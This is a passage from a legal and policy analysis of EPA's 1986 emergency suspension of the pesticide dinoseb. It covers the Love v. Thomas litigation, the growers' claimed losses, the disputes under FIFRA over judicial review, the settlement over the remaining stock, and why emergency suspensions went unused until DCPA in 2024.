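Almost all of the peanut figure came from an expected 20 per cent fall in yields. For peas, beans and berries, EPA counted only the higher cost of other treatments. It did not know how well those treatments worked, so it left out possible crop losses.

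### Two weeks for nearly a hundred crops

The Ninth Circuit reconstructed how EPA had arrived at these figures. The agency became especially worried in late June 1986, when registrants sent it two new studies. Around 1 August it told its benefits staff to evaluate dinoseb by 1 September. Roger Holtorf, an EPA economist, testified that the staff had about two weeks in total to cover nearly a hundred crops and other uses, and that those available were already fully occupied with other projects.

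The staff ranked the uses by acreage treated or pounds applied, chose about fifteen, and began with soybeans, peanuts and potatoes. Green peas and snap beans came sixth and seventh, each with about 2 per cent of national use. At that point, Holtorf said, "we flat ran out of resources". The staff never reached cucurbits (cucumbers, squash and their relatives) or caneberries (which include raspberries and blackberries).

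Ranking crops by how much of a pesticide is applied to them is a sensible way to cover most of its use quickly, but a poor guide to which growers need it most. Growers of a crop concentrated in one region may account for very little of the national use and still have no effective alternative.

The summary that went to EPA's decision-makers was a less detailed version of a May document that carried a warning not to treat it as a benefit analysis. Staff had not used outside sources to estimate the losses, citing "the sensitive nature of suspension proceedings". The judges noted that nobody had explained why the proceedings were sensitive. EPA may have feared that news of a coming ban would lead farmers to stock up or spray early. Staff did telephone some experts in the Northwest, but nobody recorded what the staff learned. Staff also listed paraquat as a substitute for dinoseb on caneberries,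 although it was not registered for that use.

### What the growers stood to lose

The plaintiffs were a berry company, an association of seventy growers and processors, and James Love, an Oregon farmer and packer, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon. They estimated that crop losses in the Northwest would reach $39.2 million in 1987. EPA's figures for peas, beans and berries add up to less than $1.8 million nationwide. The plaintiffs' estimate also covered cucurbits, but most of the difference probably arose because they counted lost crops.

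Pea growers had a problem with black nightshade, a weed with toxic berries about the size of a pea. Processors would reject a harvest that contained the berries, and in the Northwest only dinoseb controlled the weed well.

Raspberry growers used dinoseb to burn back new shoots, which raised yields and let machines harvest the fruit. The region grew about 95 per cent of the country's commercial crop. Oregon's lawyer told the appeals court that the case was about "whether we'll be able to have raspberries next year".

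The claim that raspberry growers would lose their whole crop without dinoseb was probably an exaggeration. Washington State's agriculture department reported that dinoseb raised raspberry yields by 45 to 90 per cent, so growers without it would lose roughly a third to a half of their crop. They would lose all of it only if the rest was not worth growing. That was possible, because they would also lose the savings from mechanical harvesting, and their competitors across the border in Canada could still use dinoseb.

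The $39.2 million did not include losses to food processors, which were the main employers in several small towns. Buyers came to the region for peas and beans and bought other vegetables while they were there, so growers of other crops could lose sales too. The growers had reason to make their losses look large, but the trial judge found that EPA had not rebutted expert testimony that no other spray would work in the Northwest.

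### Why the court found the order arbitrary

Judge James Redden held a two-day hearing in April 1987 and ruled for the growers the next day. EPA appealed. After deciding that it could hear the case, the Ninth Circuit agreed with him that the order was arbitrary and capricious. Judge Alex Kozinski's reasoning ran as follows:

1. EPA can suspend a pesticide only if it finds an imminent hazard, which by definition requires it to weigh benefits against risks.
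2. EPA had not investigated what these growers would lose, so it could not do even a rough weighing.
3. It knew the Northwest had unusual problems. In its own cancellation notice it had written that most substitutes gave poor control of black nightshade.
4. It could have suspended dinoseb for particular crops or regions and left the others alone.
5. The main basis for the emergency was the autumn spraying of potatoes, which was over by the time EPA published the order on 14 October.
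6. Growers of the crops in the lawsuit would not spray until the following March or April.
7. EPA therefore had about six months to study those crops or hold a suspension hearing.

The case depended on timing. Kozinski wrote that a genuine emergency might have excused EPA's neglect of the Northwest, so the agency's poor review of dinoseb's benefits did not by itself make the order unlawful.

His account of the emergency was too narrow. Thomas had acknowledged in the order that growers had already treated most of the potato crop, and he pointed to orchards, vineyards and other places where people would still be spraying. But spraying elsewhere did little to justify stopping the use on peas. EPA expected farmers to put little or no dinoseb on green peas while a suspension hearing was under way, so a ban for those months would prevent almost no exposure.

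EPA expected the same for soybeans, peanuts and cotton, which accounted for over 60 per cent of dinoseb use. Kozinski's reasoning could therefore have undermined the emergency order for most uses of the chemical, although only the Northwest crops were before the court. EPA's best defence, which Kozinski did not address, was that dinoseb sold for one crop could easily end up on another.

He was also unfair to EPA about the hearing. Thomas had set a timetable that should have produced a final decision before spring, and the hearing opened on 20 October. It ended ten days later because the registrants withdrew, and the growers had no right to request one. An ordinary suspension would have given the registrants more reason to go through with the hearing, but if they had still withdrawn, the ban could have started within days.

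A fairer criticism was that EPA did not finish its benefits study. Holtorf testified that his staff would have evaluated the remaining crops between September and March. EPA did not need the registrants' cooperation for that, and the results could have led it to exempt some crops before the season began.

### The replies from EPA and the farmworkers

EPA argued that the health risks were the same whatever the crop, and that a close look at minor uses should wait for the cancellation case. The D.C. Circuit had said much the same in 1975, when it upheld the suspension of aldrin and dieldrin. Kozinski replied that the growers in that case had treated less than 5 per cent of citrus acreage, often just as a precaution. He accepted that EPA need not study economically trivial uses separately, but he did not think a $39.2 million loss was trivial.

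EPA also relied on national averages. Growers treated only about a third of the country's green peas and a fifth of its snap beans with dinoseb, and growers in states such as Wisconsin had other options. The averages were reasonable for predicting the effect on shoppers, but they were of little use for estimating the harm to farmers in Oregon, who could lose their crops even if the price of frozen peas barely changed.

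A better review might not have changed EPA's decision. Thomas had banned dinoseb on peanuts despite an expected loss of $71 million, nearly twice what the Northwest growers claimed. Kozinski acknowledged that the health risks might justify the suspension, but he wanted EPA to weigh them against farmers' losses first. The Justice Department still maintained in its 1989 *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* that the court had been wrong on the merits, although the government did not ask the Supreme Court to review that part of the ruling.

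Farmworker unions joined the appeal on EPA's side. Farmworkers bore most of the health risk from dinoseb, while growers and processors received most of the benefit. But some farmworkers would also lose work if the crops failed.

EPA's figures allow a rough estimate of one part of the risk. About 7,850 people nationwide applied dinoseb to peas, beans and berries. EPA assumed that 5 per cent of them, or about 390, were women. If 1 per cent of those women were at a vulnerable stage of pregnancy when they sprayed, a season's work would endanger about four pregnancies nationwide, and fewer in the Northwest.

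The estimate of that risk leaves out male infertility, poisonings and women who entered the fields after spraying. Many people would think $39.2 million too high a price for avoiding only the risk it covers, particularly if employers could give the work to someone else. Nearly 490,000 women worked on American farms in 1981, and EPA could not say how much dinoseb those near treated fields absorbed. The agency was missing important information about the risks as well as the benefits.

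Registrants and others defending a pesticide normally bear the burden of proof, but they cannot meet it before an emergency order because they may not know one is coming. The ruling in effect required EPA to look for evidence on their behalf, at least when it already had signs of a serious loss.

### How much EPA has to know

Kozinski limited the ruling to the facts of the case. He wrote that if a pesticide imminently threatened human health, EPA could lawfully act before considering the economic circumstances of every affected region. He objected because EPA knew that a region might suffer disastrous losses but did not evaluate them, even in the months before the next spraying.

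The amount of research EPA must do therefore depends on how long it can safely wait. Harvey accepted limited evidence of harm from 2,4,5-T in 1979, when foresters were about to start spraying, whereas Kozinski rejected limited evidence about dinoseb's benefits when the next spraying was half a year away. The two rulings are compatible, although Harvey was far more willing to excuse a rushed investigation.

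This approach can reward delay, as Harvey's definition of an emergency does. If EPA had issued the order in March after the same two-week review, it would have had a better argument for acting without the missing research.

Holding EPA's inaction during the winter against an order it had issued in October is also odd, because courts normally judge an agency's decision on what it knew at the time. But an emergency order can last for many months, so it makes sense to expect EPA to keep investigating while the ban is in force. If EPA could defend the order forever on its original evidence, it would have little reason to look for anything better.

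### Twelve conditions the judge could not impose

Redden did not simply lift the ban. He let growers of the four crops use dinoseb in Oregon, Washington and Idaho under twelve conditions. EPA had considered several similar measures in October and rejected them as substitutes for a ban:

| Redden's condition | EPA's objection in October 1986 |
|---|---|
| No women under 45 could mix, load or apply dinoseb | Hard to enforce; no help to men, or to women exposed to drift or contaminated clothing |
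| Workers had to wear chemically resistant disposable suits and gloves | Suits could cause heat stress, and workers might mistake the fever of dinoseb poisoning for discomfort from the suit |
| Closed loading systems and, except for caneberries, enclosed tractor cabs | Margins of safety would still be well below 100 |
| Limits of 2.5 to 4.5 pounds per acre, depending on the crop | Exposure would still be too high |

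The other conditions included a ban on aerial spraying, a limit of 80 acres a day per applicator and a requirement that only certified applicators use the product. The unions argued that excluding women violated the constitutional right to equal protection, but the appeals court did not have to decide this.

The conditions would have reduced the danger, but probably not enough to reach the safety margin of 100 that EPA usually wanted. With closed loading and enclosed cabs, EPA's lowest exposure estimate for spraying emerged peas in Washington was 0.78 mg per kg a day, a margin of about 4. The suits would have had to block about 96 per cent of the remaining exposure to raise the margin to 100.

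In January 1988, after the 1987 season had passed, the Ninth Circuit threw out the conditions Judge Redden had attached to lifting the ban, because a district court can only stay an emergency suspension or leave it in force. Judge Kozinski thought Redden's order would normally have been "entirely appropriate", but Congress had left it to EPA to write such rules. He sent the case back for Redden to decide whether he would still lift the ban without conditions.

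Congress had a sensible reason for this limit, since EPA knows more than a judge about spraying equipment and safe doses. But it meant that a stay would have brought back the old labels, which required gloves, goggles and an apron for mixing but only ordinary clothing, such as long sleeves and trousers, for spraying. A judge who thought that too dangerous might leave an unlawful ban in place. Kozinski suggested that EPA could solve this by modifying its own order or holding a suspension hearing in which the growers could take part.

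### Dry peas and lentils

EPA had already modified the order for some Northwest growers. Under its regulations, people harmed by a suspension could ask for a hearing to change it if they had substantial new evidence they could not have found earlier with reasonable effort. The American Dry Pea and Lentil Association applied for a hearing on 20 January 1987. The hearing ended on 10 March, and on 30 March Thomas allowed restricted use of dinoseb on dry peas, lentils and chickpeas in Washington and Idaho. Redden modelled his conditions on this decision.

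The whole process took ten weeks. That supports the court's view that EPA could have examined the other crops over the winter, although the agency had needed a request from the growers to begin.

The Northwest Food Processors Association made its own request on 11 February. EPA refused it for green peas and snap beans on 1 April because it thought the association had too little new evidence. It had still not decided about caneberries and cucurbits when the growers went to court. Redden saw no good reason to treat these crops differently from dry peas, since the same people often sprayed them and faced the same risks. A greater need for dinoseb among dry-pea growers might have justified the difference, but EPA had barely studied what the other growers needed.

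The requirement for new evidence also did not suit an order that EPA had issued so quickly. In the summer of 1986, growers and state officials already knew much of the information the agency lacked. A strict reading of the rule could exclude that information because it was not new, even though EPA had never considered it.

### The settlement and the leftover stocks

By November 1986, only Cedar Chemical and Drexel Chemical were still contesting the cancellation of dinoseb. They settled with EPA in March 1988, two months after the growers won in the appeals court. The companies gave up their registrations and promised not to help anyone else keep dinoseb on the market, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*. In return, EPA agreed to procedures for compensating them and disposing of stock. It also let growers of certain crops in the Northwest use limited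 amounts of existing dinoseb in the 1988 and 1989 seasons.

Food processors were dissatisfied because they wanted to use the stocks on more crops, while farmworkers and environmental groups wanted no further use at all. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1988) recalled Thomas's earlier warning that women wearing state-of-the-art protective clothing would "still have no effective protection" against birth defects from dinoseb. The writer used the case to argue that Congress should reform FIFRA.

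The Ninth Circuit upheld the whole settlement on 20 March 1989, in a short order issued quickly because the matter was urgent. It gave its reasons that September in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*. Ending all use immediately could seriously harm the regional economy, and the court had already faulted EPA for ignoring this. The settlement might also lead to less dinoseb use than a full cancellation hearing, which could take months or years and which EPA might lose.

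The comparison with a full hearing was reasonable but uncertain. The court presumed that people might keep making and using dinoseb during a contested cancellation, but its 1988 ruling had covered only a few crops in three states. If EPA had kept the suspension everywhere else, the stocks it released might have been a larger share of the dinoseb that people would otherwise have used. The court acknowledged that some of the environmental groups' criticisms of EPA's risk analysis might be valid but found enough evidence to uphold the decision.

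The growers could make limited use of dinoseb for two more seasons, but nobody could legally produce more of it for sale in the United States because both remaining registrants had given up their registrations.

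## Who may challenge a suspension, and in which forum

The US Constitution bars governments from taking away property without due process, which normally means that the owner gets notice and a hearing first. An emergency suspension gives the registrant neither beforehand, even though the registrant may lose a whole season's sales. The Supreme Court has for more than a century let governments act first to protect health and safety, provided that a hearing follows.

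### Acting first and holding the hearing afterwards

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and stopped the company's business when it refused to hand them over. The company said it should have had a hearing first. The Court disagreed, since the city would have had to do something with the food until the hearing. If inspectors destroyed food, its owner could sue them afterwards, and a court would then decide whether the food had been unfit to eat.

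The modern test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. To decide how much procedure someone is owed, and when, a court weighs:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far more procedure would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure

In an emergency suspension, the first two factors favour a hearing beforehand. The registrant can lose months of sales, and EPA is more likely to make a mistake when it has heard only from its own staff and consultants. The third factor can outweigh them only if people are likely to suffer serious harm while the hearing goes on. The finding of an emergency therefore matters constitutionally as well as under FIFRA, because EPA has little justification for skipping a hearing it had time to hold.

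The later hearing also has to be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension before a hearing but still ruled for the trainer, because he could have served all 15 days before officials decided whether he deserved it. State law set no date for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide.

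FIFRA gives the registrant more protection at the start than the trainer had, because the hearing must begin promptly. But if a hearing on a seasonal pesticide took as long as the one on heptachlor and chlordane, the registrant could lose the whole season before getting a decision, much as the trainer could have served his suspension before getting one.

Due process did not guarantee a registrant the right to sue immediately. In 1970 the maker of Panogen, a mercury treatment for seeds, persuaded a district court to block a suspension that had taken effect at once under the old law. The full Seventh Circuit reversed in *Nor-Am Agricultural Products Inc v. Hardin*, in an opinion by Judge Cummings, because the company had not first used the government's own procedures. Two years later Congress let registrants challenge emergency orders directly in district court, possibly with that case in mind.

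### What registrants and users can do

Congress gave the strongest rights to registrants:

| | Registrants | Users | People exposed to the pesticide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary suspension | Can demand a hearing, which keeps the product on sale | Can ask to join a hearing but cannot demand one | Same as users |
| After an emergency order | Can demand a hearing | Can file briefs if there is a hearing | Same as users |
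| Lawsuit against an emergency order | Can sue at once | Can sue if a registrant agrees | Can ask to join in defence of the order |
| If EPA refuses to suspend | Nothing to challenge | Nothing to challenge | Can sue EPA |

A user who files a brief in a suspension hearing becomes a party to the case and, according to the Ninth Circuit, can challenge the final suspension order in an appeals court. But if the registrants never ask for a hearing, or drop it, users have no proceeding in which to file a brief.

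A user can sue immediately only if a registrant agrees. This was not a problem in 1979, when the 21 plaintiffs in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan included both registrants and users. In the dinoseb case, the Northwest growers sued with the agreement of Cedar Chemical. Five months earlier, Cedar had withdrawn its own request for a suspension hearing, but it was still contesting the cancellation. If Cedar had refused, the growers would have had no case under this part of FIFRA.

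The district court is also a better place than an appeals court to present new facts. Judge Redden heard testimony from two EPA officials and reviewed evidence that had reached the agency after the order. EPA objected that he should have kept to the agency's record. The Ninth Circuit approved of his approach, since a trial court can hear witnesses. But Redden could use the evidence only to check whether EPA had considered the relevant factors, not to decide the science for himself.

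Users can also ask EPA to reconsider a suspension, as the dry-pea growers did. They don't need a registrant's agreement, and they can go to court if EPA refuses. But they must meet the new-evidence rule, and the suspension normally stays in force while EPA considers the request.

### People who want the pesticide stopped

A farmworker or neighbour who thinks a pesticide is dangerous can ask EPA to act but cannot start a suspension hearing, because a hearing can take place only after EPA proposes or orders a suspension. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Merrell v. Thomas*, a 1986 appeals court ruling, any interested person could request a review of a registration if there was significant evidence of an unreasonable risk.

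Those who want a pesticide suspended can sue if EPA refuses. In 1971, Chief Judge Bazelon rejected the government's argument that the D.C. Circuit had no power to review the refusal to suspend DDT. Congress later wrote the right to sue into FIFRA. Under the text quoted in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*, challenges to a refusal made without a hearing now go to a district court.

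Unlike growers, these plaintiffs do not need a registrant's permission to sue, but winning gets them less. A grower who wins a stay can start spraying again. When a court finds a refusal to suspend unlawful, it normally sends the question back to EPA, and the pesticide stays on sale. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit sent back EPA's refusal to suspend aldrin and dieldrin, and the agency did not suspend them until October 1974.

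It can be hard to tell which court should hear a challenge. Appeals courts review orders that follow a "public hearing," and district courts review most other final decisions. In the 1989 dinoseb case, the Ninth Circuit counted an exchange of written briefs as a public hearing. In *United Farm Workers v. Administrator, EPA* (2010), a farmworkers' union challenged the continued use of the insecticide azinphos-methyl. Judge Noonan wrote that the only issue was whether the union had filed in the right court. The majority held, over one judge's dissent, that it had not, so it did not rule on the insecticide's safety.

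People exposed to a pesticide can also defend a suspension against a challenge. Ten farmworkers, several unions and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, joined the dinoseb appeal on EPA's side, according to the Ninth Circuit. This gave them some independence from the agency. When the government decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court, the farmworkers and unions did.

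In *Nagel v. Thomas* (1987), a dinoseb case in Michigan, Judge Enslen noted that private citizens cannot bring enforcement suits under FIFRA. If EPA bans a pesticide and a farmer sprays it anyway, a worker in the next field must rely on the government to enforce the ban.

### Two rules for the same order

The dinoseb growers had Cedar's agreement, but it was still unclear whether any court could hear them. Section 6(c) of FIFRA contains two rules that seem to conflict:

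- Under paragraph (2), if no registrant requests a hearing within five days of receiving notice, the suspension order takes effect and "shall not be reviewable by a court".
- Under paragraph (4), "any order of suspension entered prior to a hearing" is open to "immediate review" in a district court.

Paragraph (3), which creates the emergency power, adds that "paragraph (2) shall apply" to emergency orders. If EPA issues an emergency order and no hearing takes place, paragraph (4) seems to allow a lawsuit that paragraph (2) seems to forbid.

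When the growers sued in April 1987, Redden read paragraph (2) literally. He concluded that the bar did not apply because registrants had requested a hearing on dinoseb, even though they later changed their minds.

None of the later judges accepted Redden's reading. A registrant that withdraws its hearing request gives up the hearing as completely as one that never requests it. That reading would also let a registrant preserve its access to judicial review by filing a request and withdrawing it the next day.

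### The gladiolus growers

Six weeks after Judge Redden's ruling in *Love v. Thomas*, Judge Enslen dismissed a lawsuit over the same emergency order. The plaintiffs grew gladioli in Michigan and had used dinoseb against ragweed since 1956. They had relied heavily on Redden's decision.

He built his argument on Judge Harvey's comparison of emergency suspensions to restraining orders and ordinary suspensions to preliminary injunctions. He reasoned that immediate review serves only to test whether the ban had to start before the hearing. Once the registrants give up the hearing, they have in effect accepted the preliminary injunction, so letting someone else attack the restraining order would be pointless.

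Enslen's second reason was that the growers had gone to court without first asking EPA to reconsider the suspension for their crop. He accepted the government's description of reconsideration as a "safety valve" for minor uses and saw no sign that it would have been futile. He said that, to his knowledge, the only growers who had asked for it had got it. But EPA had refused the request for green peas and snap beans on 1 April, eight weeks before he ruled. The refusal suggests that reconsideration was less reliable than he thought, though it does not show that the gladiolus growers would also have failed.

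The government listed other things the growers could have done, such as filing a brief in the suspension hearing or persuading a registrant not to withdraw. The growers replied that they had apparently not known about the hearing until November, when it was already over.

### The Ninth Circuit and its critics

In January 1988 the Ninth Circuit disagreed with Enslen by two votes to one. Judge Kozinski held that paragraph (2) bars review only of ordinary suspensions, so a court can hear a challenge to an emergency order even if the registrants have given up their hearing. The Justice Department set out the opposite case in its 1989 brief to the Supreme Court:

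| Kozinski's argument | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| Paragraph (4) must cover emergency orders, because paragraph (2) already bars review of ordinary orders issued without a hearing | It covers them only while a hearing is still to come |
| No separate final order follows when registrants drop the hearing, so the emergency order is still in force and open to review | The order becomes final automatically when they withdraw |
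| Paragraph (2) describes an order that "may be issued" after notice, which does not fit an order EPA has already issued | Paragraph (3) expressly applies paragraph (2) to emergencies |
| A court can stay an emergency order until the cancellation case ends, whereas an earlier bill would have ended the stay at the suspension hearing | That concerns how long a stay lasts; the Senate probably changed it to avoid repeated lawsuits |
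| A lawsuit "may" run at the same time as a hearing, and on EPA's reading it would have to | Congress provided for "immediate" review, and the growers sued six months later |

Kozinski admitted that the question was "far from clear-cut" and that neither side's reading was entirely satisfactory. He settled it by relying on the courts' long-standing presumption that people can challenge what an agency does to them.

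Judge Norris, who dissented, called the majority's reading "tortured and hypertechnical". He pointed out that if nobody requests a hearing, an emergency suspension differs from an ordinary one only in starting five days earlier. He saw no reason why Congress would let people challenge one in court and not the other.

The judges also disagreed about whether to defer to EPA's view. Enslen did, under a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Kozinski refused because he thought courts knew more than EPA about when judicial review is available. The Supreme Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024, so Enslen's argument would be much weaker today.

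### Which reading fits the text

The government's reading fits the statute's wording somewhat better. Paragraph (3) applies paragraph (2) to emergencies with two exceptions: the suspension stays in force during the hearing, and outsiders can only file briefs. Congress could have added an exception for court review but did not.

Kozinski's solution also removes too much, because the same sentence that bars review gives registrants five days to request a hearing. If that sentence does not apply to emergencies, FIFRA sets no deadline for the request, and a registrant could presumably make it months later. Paragraph (4) would still have a use under the government's reading, since registrants could invoke it while a hearing was pending, as Dow did in 1979.

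The growers' best textual argument is based on how long a stay can last. Congress let courts block an emergency order until the cancellation case ends, and it would be odd if a court lost its power to review that order as soon as the registrants dropped the suspension hearing. The word "immediate" supports the government's position less than the government claimed. It can easily mean that people may sue without waiting for the agency to finish, and that reading sets no deadline for suing.

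Congress could have had a reason to treat the two kinds of suspension differently, contrary to what Norris and the Justice Department said. A registrant facing an ordinary suspension can keep its product on sale by requesting a hearing, so if it does not request one, it has more or less accepted the ban. An emergency order takes the product off the market whatever the registrant does, and the registrant might drop the hearing only because the season will be over before it can win. The hearing also does not cover whether there was an emergency, so if the courts cannot review the order, nobody outside EPA checks that.

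This is a good reason to prefer the Ninth Circuit's rule, but only modest evidence that Congress enacted that rule. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1989, and the conflict remains. The Ninth Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in the western states, while Enslen's binds no other judge. Lawyers still treat the Ninth Circuit's decision as the main guide. When EPA suspended DCPA in 2024, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* used it to illustrate how courts review an emergency order.

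### When the manufacturers drop out

Even under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a user can sue only if a registrant agrees, and a manufacturer may not have much reason to keep defending a product that earns it little. Congress had considered this problem for cancellations. In 1972, Edwin Crosby of the National Canners Association told a Senate subcommittee that the maker of DDT had defended the pesticide's major uses but had not paid to defend the minor ones. Congress then let anyone adversely affected by a cancellation notice request a hearing.

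That right proved weaker than it looked in *McGill v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Judge Rubin, 1979), a case about Mirex, a pesticide used against fire ants. EPA had spent three years on a cancellation hearing, with a record of more than 13,000 pages, when Allied Chemical transferred its registrations to a Mississippi state body set up to control fire ants. Four months later, that body offered to give up the registrations and phase out production if EPA stopped the hearing. EPA agreed, over the objections of users and the Department of Agriculture.

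The users asked the Fifth Circuit to make EPA finish the proceeding. Rubin found that Congress had never considered what should happen if the only registrant gave up altogether, since Crosby's example assumed that someone was still making the product. He conceded that both sides had plausible arguments, but held that users have only the rights FIFRA expressly gives them. Otherwise, any customer could force a long and expensive hearing, even if EPA and the registrant had settled the day after the notice.

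The Ninth Circuit took the same view in 1989, after Cedar and Drexel had settled with EPA over dinoseb. It held that the growers and processors who had won against EPA a year earlier could not force the agency to hold a cancellation hearing. Cedar's consent had allowed them to sue in 1987, but after the settlement they no longer had a registrant's support.

In its 1990 brief, the Justice Department argued that a hearing would have been meaningless because nobody could make the companies sell dinoseb, even if the users won. This is convincing for the long term, but it overlooks the existing stocks. A hearing could have affected who could use those stocks and on which crops, although EPA could also decide that without a hearing.

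Rubin suggested an alternative: users could register the pesticide themselves. The regulations let almost anyone apply, including people with no factory, and the evidence from the abandoned Mirex hearing would still be available. This was not much of an option for the growers who used dinoseb. EPA had announced in October 1986 that it intended to deny all pending applications for dinoseb, and Cedar and Drexel had promised not to help anyone else keep it registered. The growers would have had to find a new manufacturer and then prove that dinoseb was safe enough to sell, which its makers had given up trying to do.

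## Why the power went unused until DCPA in 2024

After the dinoseb order of October 1986, EPA went almost 38 years without another emergency suspension. It had issued five in the eight years before that, so the gap is too long to be due to chance. Congress had not removed the power, and in 1996 it made emergency orders easier to issue.

Four explanations are plausible: EPA had to compensate people who held banned stock, manufacturers gave up products before EPA had to act, *Love v. Thomas* made officials wary of the courts, or the agency lacked the staff and data it needed. Compensation explains very little after 1988, and the shortage of staff and data probably explains the most.

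### The bill for banned stock

From 1972, the government had to pay people for their stocks of a pesticide if EPA suspended and then cancelled it. Farmers, dealers and manufacturers could claim up to the cost of the product, according to EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988). EPA also had to take the stock and dispose of it at public expense if the holder asked.

This became expensive, as Ferguson and Gray (1989), in *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, describe. (Ferguson was general counsel of the pesticide makers' trade association, and Gray was an EPA attorney.)

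| Pesticide | Payments to holders | Stock to dispose of |
|---|---|---|
| 2,4,5-T and silvex | Over $30 million claimed, including claims for EDB | About 1.4 million pounds of granules and 35,000 gallons of liquid |
| EDB | Included above | Still in storage, awaiting a safe method |
| Dinoseb | Up to $40 million expected | 3 to 5 million gallons |

Congress expected disposal of all these chemicals to cost more than $195 million. With the payments, the total would be about $265 million, more than four times the EPA pesticide programme's annual operating budget of about $60 million. Most of the money for the 2,4,5-T, silvex and EDB claims eventually came from elsewhere in the government, but disposing of EDB used up programme funds. Representative Synar complained in 1987 that this was "irrevocably compromising" EPA's efforts to find and suspend other unsafe pesticides.

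The rule discouraged suspension in particular because holders could claim compensation only if EPA had both suspended and cancelled a product. Officials who wanted a dangerous pesticide off the market therefore had a financial reason to cancel it without suspending it first, even though that was slower.

Congress largely removed that reason in October 1988. Since then, only end users such as farmers have had an automatic right to payment, and the money comes from a general Treasury fund for claims against the government. Manufacturers are paid only if Congress specifically appropriates the money. Sellers must refund their customers unless they gave written notice at the time of sale that they would not. Congress also moved most of the cost of disposal to the industry and gave EPA the power to order recalls of suspended and cancelled products.

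The timing therefore counts against compensation as an explanation. EPA issued all five orders while it was liable for these costs, and none for almost 36 years after Congress relieved it of them. The compensation bills arrived late, so officials may not have foreseen them in 1979. They could have made EPA cautious in 1987 and 1988, but they can't explain why the power went unused from the 1990s until 2024.

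### Manufacturers who leave before EPA acts

The threat of suspension can take a pesticide off the market without an order. In *Regulating Pesticides*, a 1993 report to the federal body that studies administrative procedure, Hornstein wrote that EPA settled most cancellation questions through negotiation because both sides knew how burdensome a formal hearing would be. His case histories include negotiations over the weedkillers atrazine and amitrole, and over mercury in paint.

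But Hornstein also thought the cost of hearings put pressure on EPA to compromise. When EPA issued no order, either the company or EPA may have given way. It is often hard to tell which, since EPA could negotiate label changes privately, and critics had accused it of making secret deals.

The insecticide chlorpyrifos is a partial example. EPA's hearing docket lists a notice of intent to cancel chlorpyrifos registrations in December 2022, and in August 2024 the agency cancelled certain chlorpyrifos products and uses at the registrants' request. However, EPA had threatened cancellation rather than emergency suspension, and the registrants may have had other reasons for their request.

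DCPA is a clearer case. On 27 March 2024, EPA wrote to the herbicide's manufacturer, AMVAC Chemical Corporation, that it might cancel DCPA or seek an emergency suspension. The threat partly worked. By the end of April, AMVAC had stopped selling its last DCPA product for farm use and had offered much tighter restrictions.

Companies dropped other products for commercial reasons. The 1988 amendments forced them to pay for modern tests of older pesticides, and Ferguson and Gray expected up to a third of all registrations to disappear as a result, many simply because the tests cost more than the product was worth. The older products were also the most likely targets for suspension, so companies presumably abandoned some that might have led to an emergency order.

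EPA also had an easier way to suspend a pesticide. Since 1978 it has been able to suspend a registration when the company fails to supply required data, without having to prove that the pesticide is dangerous. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that EPA has done this repeatedly.

Negotiation and attrition therefore probably prevented some emergency orders, but nobody can count the suspensions that EPA would otherwise have issued.

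### Fear of losing in court

When farmworker unions asked the Supreme Court to overturn *Love v. Thomas*, they predicted that the decision would "inhibit the Agency from using its emergency powers at all". They warned that the Court might not get another chance to correct it.

Acting Solicitor General William Bryson replied for the Justice Department in a March 1989 brief that these fears were speculative. He accepted that the ruling might sometimes have a chilling effect on EPA, but not a uniform or pervasive one. If the science was difficult, he wrote, the agency might prefer to argue it in one suspension hearing instead of several district courts. It might also find an order hard to enforce if growers kept suing.

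EPA issued no emergency order for another 35 years, as the unions had predicted, but the shortage of staff and data would have led to the same result. An order that EPA prepared and then dropped because of the ruling would be better evidence of the ruling's effect, but no such case is known.

Bryson and the unions were arguing about who could sue. The Ninth Circuit's other holding in *Love v. Thomas*, that EPA must examine growers' losses, may have mattered more because EPA has to do that work before every emergency order, whether or not anybody sues. In 1986 its staff spent about two weeks on the benefits of dinoseb. EPA finished its assessment of DCPA's benefits more than a year before it issued the order. The decision probably made emergency orders slower to prepare, even if it did not deter officials from issuing them.

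### Too few staff and too little data

EPA would struggle to declare an emergency without data on a pesticide's hazards. According to Ferguson and Gray, the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1984 that only 10 per cent of pesticides in use had enough data for a complete hazard assessment. Congress had wanted EPA to re-examine all older pesticides by 1976, but Hornstein found that the agency had finished only seven per cent of them by January 1993.

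Procedure took up much of EPA's time. Formal cancellation hearings had averaged more than 1,000 days. The agency had created a less formal review to avoid them, but this review took nine years for the fungicide captan and more than twelve for a group of other fungicides. William Reilly, then Administrator, complained in 1989 that the country "cancels trading in bad stock faster than it gets rid of a bad pesticide".

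Until 1996, EPA also had to issue a cancellation notice with any suspension, so even a temporary ban could commit its staff to years of litigation. Hornstein recommended separating the two decisions. Congress did so for emergencies, but EPA issued no emergency orders for another 28 years, so this requirement can't have been the main obstacle. The change was fairly small, since EPA still had to issue the cancellation notice within 90 days and be ready to defend it.

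When EPA announced the DCPA order, it called suspending or cancelling a pesticide "resource and time intensive", partly because of FIFRA's procedures. The DCPA case supports this explanation, although the explanation also excuses the agency's slowness.

### Nine years for one study

Farmers used DCPA to stop weeds coming up among young vegetables. They applied about 84,000 pounds a year, mostly in California, according to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate*. Broccoli growers used it most widely, on about 14 per cent of the crop.

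By 1999 EPA had signs that DCPA affected the thyroid in rats. In 2013 it demanded more than 20 studies from AMVAC, the most important of which was a thyroid study in pregnant rats and their young. AMVAC sent a preliminary report on that study in May 2021, more than five years after the deadline, and the full study in August 2022, four months after EPA had moved to suspend DCPA's registration over missing data.

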